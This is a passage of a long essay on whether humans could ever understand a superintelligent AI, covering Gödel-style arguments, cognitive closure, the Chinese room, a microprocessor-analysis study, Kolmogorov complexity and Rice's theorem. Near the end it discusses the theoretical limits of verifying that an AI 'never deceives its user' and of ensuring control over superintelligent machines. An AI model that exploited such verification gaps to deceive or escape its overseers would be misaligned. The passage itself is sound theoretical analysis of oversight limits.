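Charlesworth's theorem grew out of a claim Gödel made in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions are absolutely unsolvable. The argument starts from the assumption that human mathematical reasoning works like a formal system, a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If our reasoning were such a system, it would be true that it is consistent, but we could never prove it.

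This argument is weak because it requires humans never to contradict themselves. In standard logic, anyone who accepts a single contradiction can prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the statement that their own reasoning is consistent. Accepting one contradiction would therefore undo Gödel's argument. Charlesworth points out that Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research. When researchers asked people to estimate magnitudes, a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. Experiments by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird also suggest that people reason more by imagining how things might be than by applying formal rules.

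Charlesworth therefore assumes almost nothing about the reasoner. It can be a whole team, and it can be inconsistent or often wrong. Only its first answer to each question counts, if it gives one. His theorem says that at least one of two things is true of any such reasoner. Either no program can accurately reproduce its answers, or the reasoner can't correctly say whether a particular program ever halts. Anyone who has a program that reproduces the reasoner's answers can use it to construct the halting question that the reasoner will fail to answer correctly.

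We can see this with an imaginary mathematician, Alice, and a program P that reproduces all her answers. We use P to build another program, D, which works out how Alice will answer the question "Does D halt or run for ever?" and then does the opposite, so either answer she gives is wrong. If she never answers, P never produces an answer either, so D runs for ever waiting for one, and Alice never tells us that it does.

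Alice has to choose between two opposite statements because the theorem would fail if she only had to say whether some true statement is true. A reasoner who said "true" to everything would get that question right without understanding anything.

Alice's blind spot is real but narrow. She can follow the construction of D and see exactly why she can't answer. Her colleague Bob can wait for her answer and then say the opposite. The theorem also holds for a rock, which never answers any question, as Charlesworth himself notes, so we can learn little from it about how much a mathematician can understand.

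If a superintelligence runs as software, a program that reproduces its answers must exist, so the theorem implies that the superintelligence has a blind spot about itself. A human could wait, as Bob did, and then answer the question it fails on. The theorem doesn't imply that humans have a blind spot about the superintelligence.

Charlesworth derives that no group of people could fully master an AI that accurately simulates the group itself, even if the group includes computers that do the tedious work. He adds that it might not be surprising if the group couldn't understand an AI superior to it, but he doesn't offer this as a theorem. His result would bear more directly on our question if a superintelligence contained an exact simulation of everyone trying to understand it. Even then, it would guarantee only that they would fail on specially built questions about themselves. Charlesworth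 compares the limit to the speed of light, which is no reason to stop building faster particle accelerators.

### Concepts we cannot form

The arguments so far have been about size and logic, but humans might also lack the right concepts and be unable to acquire them in any amount of time. The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

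McGinn compares the minds of different species. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't. Electrons are no less real because monkeys can't conceive of them. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it could notice many of the things that atoms explain, so the physical world would always puzzle it.

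McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. When we look inward we find the experience but not its link to the brain, and he argues that studying the brain won't give us the missing concept either. He compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

A superintelligence might use concepts that we can't grasp, just as monkeys can't grasp the concept of an electron. A person could then trace every step of its thinking without ever forming the idea needed to understand the steps. Slowing the machine down wouldn't help, so Yampolskiy's concession about time doesn't affect this argument. Martin Rees has made a similar comparison, which Deutsch rejected. In Scientific American's *Is science infinite*, Rees suggests that science may reach such limits first with very complex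 systems, such as our own brains.

The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would differ from us as we differ from other animals. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis doubt this in *The end of science?* (2020). They suggest that other animals may be unable to grasp some things, just as an adding machine can only add, while human thought, with its languages and tools, may be indefinitely extensible, like a universal computer. This is close to Deutsch's view and needs the same support, because it is an analogy rather than a theorem about brains.

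McGinn's account of why we fail to understand consciousness also makes his idea harder to apply to a computed mind. He later conjectured that humans understand things by breaking them down into basic elements and finding the laws that relate those elements. He thinks this method fails for consciousness, but a program already consists of simple elements and the rules that relate them. If McGinn is right about how we understand things, computations are the kind of thing we are best equipped to understand. We might then understand a superintelligence's reasoning, while any consciousness it had remained as mysterious as our own.

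McGinn's idea also gives us no reliable way to tell a closed question from one we just haven't answered yet. He admits that the long failure to explain consciousness is "scarcely conclusive" and that some new Einstein might still solve the problem. He gives the example of John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong.

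McGinn's main evidence is how deeply the problem baffles us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that this bafflement may show that we couldn't grasp the true theory intuitively, but not that we couldn't find it, write it down and use it. Quantum mechanics describes particles in a superposition of two locations, which almost nobody can picture, but physicists still use the theory to make very accurate predictions. Asier Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, complains that McGinn offers an intuition and not a proper argument, so critics have no premises to reject.

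Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have noticed that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that curved space-time and quantum wave functions would always be beyond human understanding. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now work with both. Boudry and his co-authors therefore argue that anyone who says a problem is closed to us should show that no possible combination of tools for extending our minds, including those not yet invented, would bring us any closer to a solution.

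Nobody could meet that standard, whether or not some questions are closed to us, so the fact that nobody has met it is weak evidence either way. The history of science is weak evidence for a similar reason. Its successes include only questions we could answer, and a question closed to us would look just like one we haven't answered yet. The successes do show that people have been too quick to call questions closed, but not that every such claim will turn out to be wrong. Boudry and colleagues agree that some theories may never become fully comprehensible.

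McGinn's general point is therefore more secure than his example. Human minds work in a particular way, and nothing guarantees that this way can solve every problem we can recognise. But we can't infer from this how likely a superintelligence is to have concepts closed to us, or how we would know that we had met such a concept.

### More than seven things at once

Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, one that is smarter than us and not just faster, raises the same issue without relying on consciousness. It is hard to say exactly what this better quality would consist of. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests further research to measure the quality of intelligence separately from its speed and to list cognitive talents that are feasible but that nobody has. Our lack of such a talent might be like the inability to recognise faces that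 some people are born with.

Humans can think about only a few things at once, which is the best reason to expect a difference between us and a superintelligence that time can't make up for. Suppose a superintelligence can hold a thousand items in mind, and one of its concepts is a pattern in how all thousand affect each other. A person who can hold seven items, which is Yampolskiy's figure, could study seven, make notes and go on to the next seven. Given unlimited time, they could trace every part of the pattern this way without ever having the concept.

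Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly such concepts can outgrow us. If an outcome depends on n conditions, each of which is either met or not met, there are 2^n cases:

| Conditions | Cases |
|---|---|
| 7 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

If a rule's outcome in each case is unrelated to its outcomes in the others, the only complete description of the rule is a table of all the cases. A mind with enough memory could consult the whole table as easily as we remember a friend's name. A person could look up any single case but would have no description of the rule short enough to reason with.

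But a concept can involve many conditions without being hard to understand. For example, the rule "an odd number of the forty conditions are met" depends on every condition, because changing any one of them changes the answer. Yet a person can apply it by going through the conditions one at a time and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. A concept would be beyond us only if it depended on many things at once and could not be broken into smaller parts.

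People have become very good at breaking things into parts. Few of us can remember the twelve digits 149217761945 after one glance, but they are easy to remember as the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. Psychologists call this *chunking*. A chunk takes up one place in memory however much it contains, and chunks can be combined into larger chunks. Boudry and colleagues describe analogies that build on each other in a similar way. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had already explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain.

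Notation helps in another way, by replacing a picture we can't form with a rule we can follow. Nobody can visualise a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, the way they can visualise a cube. But moving a line sideways makes a square, moving a square upwards makes a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. Each move doubles the number of corners, so the tesseract has 16. It also doubles the number of edges and adds a new edge for every corner of the old shape, so the tesseract has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. To work this out, we only need to keep two or three numbers in mind at a time.

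Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, also noted that computers can carry out long deductions without the limits of human short-term memory. This extends what people can calculate, but it helps them understand more only if someone can take in what the computer has found.

People can sometimes develop an intuition for what they could at first only calculate. Boudry and colleagues write that students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, because they have no feeling for what it means. After years of practice, experts can often tell what kind of result to expect before doing the full calculation, or sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. They still need the mathematics, but they have acquired an intuition that evolution didn't give them.

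These successes all depended on the subject having parts that people could consider separately. Chunking works because we can usually ignore what is inside a chunk. If every digit of 1492 affected every digit of 1776 and 1945, grouping the digits into years would not help us see how they interact. Past successes therefore give us reason to expect that we could learn many of a superintelligence's concepts, but not that we could learn all of them, since some might not have parts we could consider separately.

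Boudry and colleagues add that people can divide the work among themselves. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community does. A thousand people who each understand one part of a superintelligence's reasoning might understand all of it in the same sense. This works only if each person can tell the others what matters about their part in a message short enough to use. If the parts depend on each other too much for that, the group has the same problem as a single person.

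Boudry and colleagues expect that each further step in human understanding will take more effort than the last, but that progress will never reach a point where it has to stop. They allow, however, that there may be future theories that only a few people can grasp, and eventually some that nobody can.

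## Whether following every step amounts to understanding

Yampolskiy and Aaronson agree that a person could in theory trace a superintelligence's computation step by step, but they disagree about what the person would know afterwards.

### The dog that does calculus

In an online discussion of Aaronson's conjecture, Eliezer Yudkowsky did not dispute that superintelligences are Turing machines, or the slowdown factor of 10^20. But he thought the argument might prove too much. A well-trained, immortal and very fast dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus, so the same reasoning might show that dogs can understand calculus. He said he didn't know whether Aaronson meant this.

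The dog would have to learn at most 28 rules to run Minsky's universal machine. Suppose a trainer lays out a long row of boxes with one of four toys in each, and the dog carries one of seven coloured balls. The toys are the machine's symbols and the ball is its state. One rule might be that if the dog is carrying the red ball and finds a bone, it replaces the bone with a ring, swaps the red ball for the blue one and moves one box to the left. If the toys encode Mathematica and a request to integrate x², the dog will eventually leave a row of toys that encodes x³/3. It will have carried out every step of the computation without knowing anything about integrals.

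At Aaronson's guess for k, no human could live long enough to follow even one second of the AI's thinking. If he can set aside boredom and mortality for humans, we can do the same for dogs, so it doesn't help a defender of Aaronson to object that a real dog would lose interest.

A better answer is that dogs can't form explanations. A person who works through the same rules can notice that some group of steps always does the same job, guess why, and test the guess. Aaronson's conjecture is about a reasonably intelligent human, and Deutsch thinks only humans have gained the ability to explain things.

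This answer is convincing about dogs, but it leaves the defender relying on Deutsch's separate claim that humans are universal explainers. The dog and the human can run exactly the same programs, so universality can't explain why only the human can understand calculus. Without Deutsch's claim, we might be able to follow every rule of a superintelligence's program and still not see the point, like the dog running Mathematica. The dog example shows that the theorems allow this possibility, but not that we are in that position.

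### The person in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because this person runs the program and understands no Chinese.

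Many critics gave what philosophers call the systems reply, which says that the person is only one part of a larger system, along with the rule book and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work in their head, and still not know what a single Chinese word means. His critics could say that the memorised program is a separate system running in the person's head.

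Both sides accept that the person who carries out the steps need not understand Chinese. The systems reply therefore doesn't help someone who wants to understand a superintelligence by tracing its computation. If the reply is correct, the understanding belongs to the mind being computed on paper, and the clerk only writes out the steps. Einstein's remark about his pencil describes a different case, because he could read his notes, understand the results and reason further with them, which a clerk with warehouses full of symbols could not do.

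Searle's person also never studies the rule book to find out why it works. Whether that would help depends on what is in the book. It might be a giant table that lists the next reply for every possible conversation so far, in which case the person would find no reasons for the replies. Ten exchanges, each with 1,000 possible remarks, would already need about 10^30 entries. Aaronson points out that a table for any realistic conversation would be finite, though far too big to fit in the observable universe.

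Unlike a huge table, a program short enough to exist would at least give a curious person in the room something to discover. Aaronson describes a common response to Searle, that nobody could explain how a compact, efficient program converses so well without supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. He declines to say whether such a program would be conscious. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, similarly distinguish computing an answer from solving a problem, and hold that a huge table only computes. They also repeat Ian Parberry's objection that nobody could search such a table fast enough to keep up a conversation. Slowing the conversation down enough would solve that problem, but the person using the table would still have no idea why any reply was a good one.

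Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981) imagines a book with a page for every neuron in Einstein's brain. Each page records in numbers how its neuron responds to signals from other neurons and how it changes with experience. A reader can turn a question into signals in the neurons for hearing, work through the pages, and turn the activity of the neurons for speech into Einstein's answer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a reader who spent one second on each page would need about 2,700 years to read the book once.

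The reader could learn relativity from the answers, but they would be learning it through conversation, not from the numbers on the pages. They might understand the theory completely without knowing what in those billions of pages led Einstein to it. Einstein couldn't have told them, since nobody can observe their own neurons at work. Understanding a mind's ideas is therefore different from understanding the mind. Conversation also works only if the other mind can and will explain itself truthfully, and people would most need analysis when they couldn't rely on that.

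### Three levels of a long multiplication

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels. We can ask what problem it solves (the computational level), what procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and how its physical parts carry out that procedure (the implementation level).

We can apply the levels to a long multiplication that Šekrst and Skansi work through, 771 × 81. A child multiplies 771 by 1 to get 771, then 771 by 8 to get 6,168, puts a zero on the end to make 61,680, and adds the two results to get 62,451. Now suppose someone who has never heard of multiplication does the same, using a table that gives a pair of squiggles for any two squiggles, and instructions on where to write each one. They also end up with 62451.

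This person has everything that matters at the level of implementation, namely the marks and the paper. They also carry out the algorithm perfectly but don't know why it works. It works because 81 is 80 + 1, so 771 × 81 is the sum of 771 × 80 and 771 × 1, and the extra zero turns 771 × 8 into 771 × 80. Their instructions include where to put the zero but not why. They know nothing at the computational level, so they couldn't tell you that 62,451 is the number of tiles in 771 rows of 81. If they then added up 81 copies of 771, they would get the same squiggles and not know why.

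A person can also know the top level and nothing below it. Someone with a pocket calculator knows that it multiplies but may not know how, and we can predict that a strong chess program will beat us without being able to predict any of its moves. Tracing starts at the bottom level, with the physical marks and the rules for changing them. Aaronson's and Deutsch's arguments both depend on humans being able to work up from there.

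### A microprocessor with no secrets

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether a method has revealed how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the standard methods on something people do understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and Atari's video game console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 active transistors were connected. A simulation based on this wiring diagram gave Jonas and Kording a complete trace of the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

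Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in a few registers, and moves to the next. The unit that does the arithmetic is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Many engineering students learn this. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

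They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into types according to their connections. It found groups with different jobs, such as transistors that store a value and transistors that invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups explained little about how the processor works.

Next they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed and another didn't, so a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong isn't specific to that game.

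Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a neuron firing. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, which in a brain might suggest a role in vision, but they knew that the ones they examined had no direct connection with brightness. Pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, yet treating them as independent gave very poor predictions of the activity of 64 transistors together. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms very like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.

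Another method, Granger causality, tests whether a region's activity can be predicted better from its own past and another region's past together than from its own past alone. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of its arithmetic. But during Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and during Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real features of the processor, but they don't explain how it computes.

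All the methods found some structure in the data, but none led to the explanation that engineers already had. This is strong evidence that someone can have a complete trace, analyse it with a good deal of statistics, and still not understand the chip. It isn't evidence of a limit on human minds, since people designed the chip. Jonas and Kording also blame the approaches rather than the neuroscientists. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, used methods that look for hierarchy, or known that there were adders to look for.

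Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported mixed reactions when the work first appeared in 2016. Some who heard Jonas present it at a workshop told him he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains behave partly at random, have spare circuits for when others fail, and rewire themselves whenever they learn. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Sejnowski thought methods suited to one shouldn't be expected to work on the other. But another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, said the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

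The straw man charge is partly fair. Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive, and a more patient investigator with the same simulation might have found the adders. Sejnowski's objections matter less here because they are about brains. People could record and repeat every step of a superintelligence running on digital chips, as they can with the 6502. But if they had trained it instead of designing it, it would be more like a brain, because nobody would have a diagram naming its parts.

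Trained neural networks already present this problem. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understood those lines and could read every weight in the trained network, but they couldn't say how it recognised a cat. Others have since explained some circuits inside such networks. People might similarly understand how a superintelligence was built without understanding how it thinks.

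Lillicrap and Kording argue that people have so far needed a compact description to meaningfully understand anything. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three simple rules never loses. A clerk could trace every game without noticing those rules.

### Tests that a tracer would fail

One way to test whether someone understands the multiplication or is only tracing its steps is to change the numbers. If the problem were 771 × 82, someone who understood it would add another 771 to the old answer and get 63,222, while the person with the squiggles would have to start again. People can pass such a test without putting their understanding into words. Aaronson gives the example of a four-year-old who has never heard that addition is commutative but wouldn't expect to make a stack of books taller by rearranging it.

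A related test is whether someone can predict something about the result without running the process. The answer to 771 × 81 must end in 1, because 1 × 1 does, and must be more than 56,000, because 700 × 80 is 56,000. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli proposed a test like this for neural networks, which researchers can simulate completely but admit they don't understand. Prediction by itself is weak evidence of understanding, as with the onlooker who could guess the next figure on Turing's tape.

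Finding errors is harder to do without understanding. Suppose the table of squiggles has a misprint and gives 54 for 7 × 8. The tracer will report 60,251, and anyone who checks the work against the table will find every step correct. Someone who knows what multiplication is can find the misprint, because 7 × 8 must be eight more than 6 × 8, which is 48. Similarly, by tracing a superintelligence we could confirm that it had followed its program, but not that its reasoning was good.

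In a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed repair as a test of understanding. Knuth's test is whether someone can teach the thing to a computer, which means rebuilding it as a program. But if a mind is already a program, anyone can rebuild it by copying a file.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, offer a stricter version. Anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit must be able to find a smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a new way we choose, so they can't just replace the whole circuit. They must also find the changes with a short program that can make only a few trials on the circuit, which rules out storing a full simulation and trying everything.

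Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no program can pass this test for every circuit. They use Rice's theorem, by which no general method can determine whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. They also give simple circuits for which people can pass the test. Their result leaves open whether a particular superintelligence would be one of the hard cases.

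The limit on trials is essential. With a copy of the machine and unlimited time, a tracer could answer questions about changed conditions by changing the copy and running it, and could predict what the original will do by running the copy ahead of it. They could even repair the original by trying every possible change. The 6502 has just over six million pairs of transistors, and someone who tested them all might find a repair without learning anything about processors.

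Aaronson's own view of knowledge causes trouble for his conjecture. He suggests that knowing Spanish means having a method for answering a large range of questions, and he would add "in a reasonable amount of time". People slowed down by a factor of 10^20 would not meet that last condition. Aaronson could reply that people need the extra time only to find an account of the AI, and that once they have it, they will answer quickly. The conjecture would then be that such an account always exists and that people can find it.

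A person can also pass some tests of understanding and fail others. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1,591, though the answer is the same fact. So when someone claims that we could or couldn't understand a superintelligence, we need to know which questions they mean.

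Aaronson wrote that a human could understand the AI "perfectly well", so his claim seems to require that humans pass all of the tests. Deutsch's claim requires less. He denies that anyone could predict such a mind without running it, and his argument is about the explanations it has, not its machinery. His claim holds if humans could apply any theory the AI came up with to new cases and find the theory's mistakes, even if they couldn't repair the AI.

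Yampolskiy denies that people could always have an explanation they can grasp that correctly answers every question about why the AI decided as it did. Someone who could answer 95 out of 100 such questions would not meet his standard. He can therefore allow that people might predict many of the AI's decisions and repair many of its faults, which is much of what we usually mean by understanding a machine. He contradicts Aaronson's "perfectly well", but not necessarily Deutsch, who claims only that we could grasp the explanations the AI has. If some of its decisions have no explanation shorter than the whole computation, the AI may not have an explanation of them either.

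## Whether a short explanation exists and can be found

Mathematicians have exact results about when a short description of something exists, and others about whether anyone can find it.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Switching from one programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in the other.

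A million digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits to write out, but a program of a few thousand bits can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses take a million bits, and the chance that any program at least 100 bits shorter can print them is below one in 10^29.

Yampolskiy's compression argument works only if a superintelligent mind resembles the coin tosses, but a trained AI system can be more like pi. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network had more than twenty million weights. If the training had used a fixed list of pseudo-random numbers and run every step in a fixed order, a fairly short program containing the rules and the training code would print every weight exactly.

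Nobody could explain one of AlphaZero's moves just by reading the short program that trains it, because they would first have to repeat the training. The computer scientist Charles Bennett called objects like the trained system *deep*, meaning that a short program can produce them, but only after running for a very long time. So even if a superintelligence has a short description, people may not be able to use that description as an explanation.

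Even if a short explanation exists, humans may be unable to find it. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. That longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program so short can print.

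Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a fixed level of complexity that no particular string can be proved to exceed. Someone could prove that a mind has a short description by producing one, but if the cutoff for "short" is above that level, nobody could prove from those axioms that the mind has no short description, even if it has none.

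### How complex a general learner has to be

A superintelligence would presumably be very good at learning patterns. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn a sufficiently wide range of patterns must be complex.

Legg's predictors are programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant.

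The proof turns each predictor into a sequence that it gets wrong. We run the predictor, write down the opposite of its guess, and repeat. A predictor that always guesses 0 gives the sequence 1111... One that starts with 0 and then repeats the last digit it saw gives 1010... The program for the new sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that reverse each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on every sequence below a certain complexity can't be simple.

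A mind that could learn every pattern of up to a billion bits would need a program of about a billion bits, roughly the text of two hundred long books, so nobody could write its whole method on a page. But a superintelligence only has to do much better than humans, and the theorem sets no minimum program length for a mind that learns a great many patterns and misses some simple ones. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 has a very short program, yet it learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex the opening.

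A complex program can also be easy to understand. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly more complex than it has to be. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until each one that prints forever has printed enough digits. It then picks a program whose output matches the sequence so far and copies that program's next digit. To stop running the programs at the right time, the predictor must contain the number of them that print forever, and this number accounts for nearly all of its complexity. We may never learn the number, but we know what it is for and why the method works.

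Legg also found that the sequences which only complex predictors can learn take an extraordinarily long time to compute. A single, very simple predictor will learn any sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps, which covers any pattern we are likely to meet. But this predictor tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so after 100 digits it would need about 10^61 steps to make its next guess. A mind that has to answer in a reasonable time can't work like this, so it may need a much longer program full of particular shortcuts, though how much longer doesn't follow from Legg's theorem.

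Legg also proved a limit on what anyone can prove about such minds. Any consistent set of axioms has a complexity threshold, and for any level above it, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor, which is impossible because the predictor would be much more complex than the program. Legg estimated that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. He concluded that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The result only rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to such a level. Someone could still prove that a predictor never guesses 1 twice in a row, or explain why it does well on a particular kind of sequence.

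### Computations without a shortcut

A person might know exactly how a mind works and still be unable to predict what it will do without performing as much computation as the mind does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no way to predict its behaviour with much less computation than running it takes.

His best-known example is Rule 30, a rule for repeatedly recolouring a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these was true at the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in how the sequence continues. Nobody has found a shortcut for working out its colour after a billion steps, or proved that none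 exists.

Rule 90 is just as short, but it has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. We again start from one black cell and number every second cell in row t from 0 to t, beginning at the left edge of the pattern. Cell k is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. In row 6 (110 in binary), cell 2 (010) is black and cell 1 (001) is white. A person can work out a cell in row one billion this way in a minute or two. People can't tell from a rule's length whether it has a shortcut.

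The closest thing to a proof of Wolfram's idea is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in about n³ steps when the input has n symbols, but that no program can solve in about n² steps. For an input of 1,000 symbols, n³ is a billion steps and n² is a million.

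The same reasoning rules out a fast forecaster that works for all programs. Suppose a forecaster could predict in a thousand steps what any program will have answered after a million. We could then write a program that runs the forecaster on the program's own text and answers the opposite of the forecast. This program would finish well within a million steps, and the forecast would be wrong. A forecaster that is right about every program must therefore take about as long as the programs it forecasts.

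This theorem shows that some programs have no shortcut, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be one of them. It also applies to methods that must work for infinitely many inputs. Any single run has a shortcut, because someone who knows its result can write it down. Deutsch may be right that nobody could predict an AGI without running it, but to derive this from the theorem he would have to show that thinking is like the contrary program and not like Rule 90.

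### Simple laws for complicated systems

Even an irreducible process can obey simple laws. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. A tiny error in our estimate of a molecule's position grows with every collision, so we can't predict the molecule's path for long. Yet we can predict that halving the air's volume at constant temperature will double its pressure.

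The gas law works because pressure is the total effect of an enormous number of molecular impacts. Random differences between molecules largely cancel out, and with N molecules the pressure typically fluctuates by about one part in the square root of N. For our litre of air, that is less than one part in a hundred billion. Someone who needs to know the pressure can therefore ignore nearly everything about the molecules.

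A mind might have laws like this, but differences between its parts don't average out as easily as differences between gas molecules, which are alike and mostly act independently. A mind's parts work together, and a single "not" in a sentence can reverse a decision. An analyst who averaged the activity of a superintelligence could easily lose the information they wanted.

Programs often have a different kind of regularity, which comes from their purpose. When a good sorting program alphabetizes a million names, nobody could say offhand which two names it will compare at step five million, but we can prove from the way the program works that the list will end up in order. That proof fully explains why the program works, even though most of its steps remain unpredictable. Similarly, we might be able to understand why a superintelligence's method works, even though irreducibility would prevent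 us from knowing its every move in advance.

### Why no method can analyse every program

Even if a short explanation exists, someone still has to find it. No general method can work out what every program does, because Turing's work shows that no method can solve even the *halting problem*, the problem of telling for every program whether it ever stops.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this limit to everything else about which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

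We can see why by considering a simple property, correctly adding any two numbers. Suppose a checker could recognise every program that does this. To find out whether some program P ever stops, we write a new program Q that takes two numbers, runs P to the end, ignores the result, and then adds the numbers. If P stops, Q adds correctly. If P runs for ever, Q never gives an answer. Checking Q would therefore tell us whether P stops. No method can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, including "never deceives its user", if anyone could define that exactly.

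Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from analysing a particular program. A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no", and people could decline to run any program that gets a "don't know". Rice's theorem implies that a checker which is never wrong will answer "don't know" for some programs, but these need not be the programs people want to use.

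The theorem also doesn't cover questions about how a program is built. Some Turing machines have exactly four states and others don't, and anyone can tell which by counting. Fox therefore partly disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that nobody could ensure control over superintelligent machines in general because doing so would solve the halting problem. Fox thinks it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral, depending on whether the trait concerns only the machine's outputs or also things such as its running time.

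### What a time limit costs

The halting problem can be solved for real computers because their memory is finite. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible states. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. To learn whether a 10-bit machine halts, an analyst has to watch at most 1,024 steps, but for a 300-bit machine the limit is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

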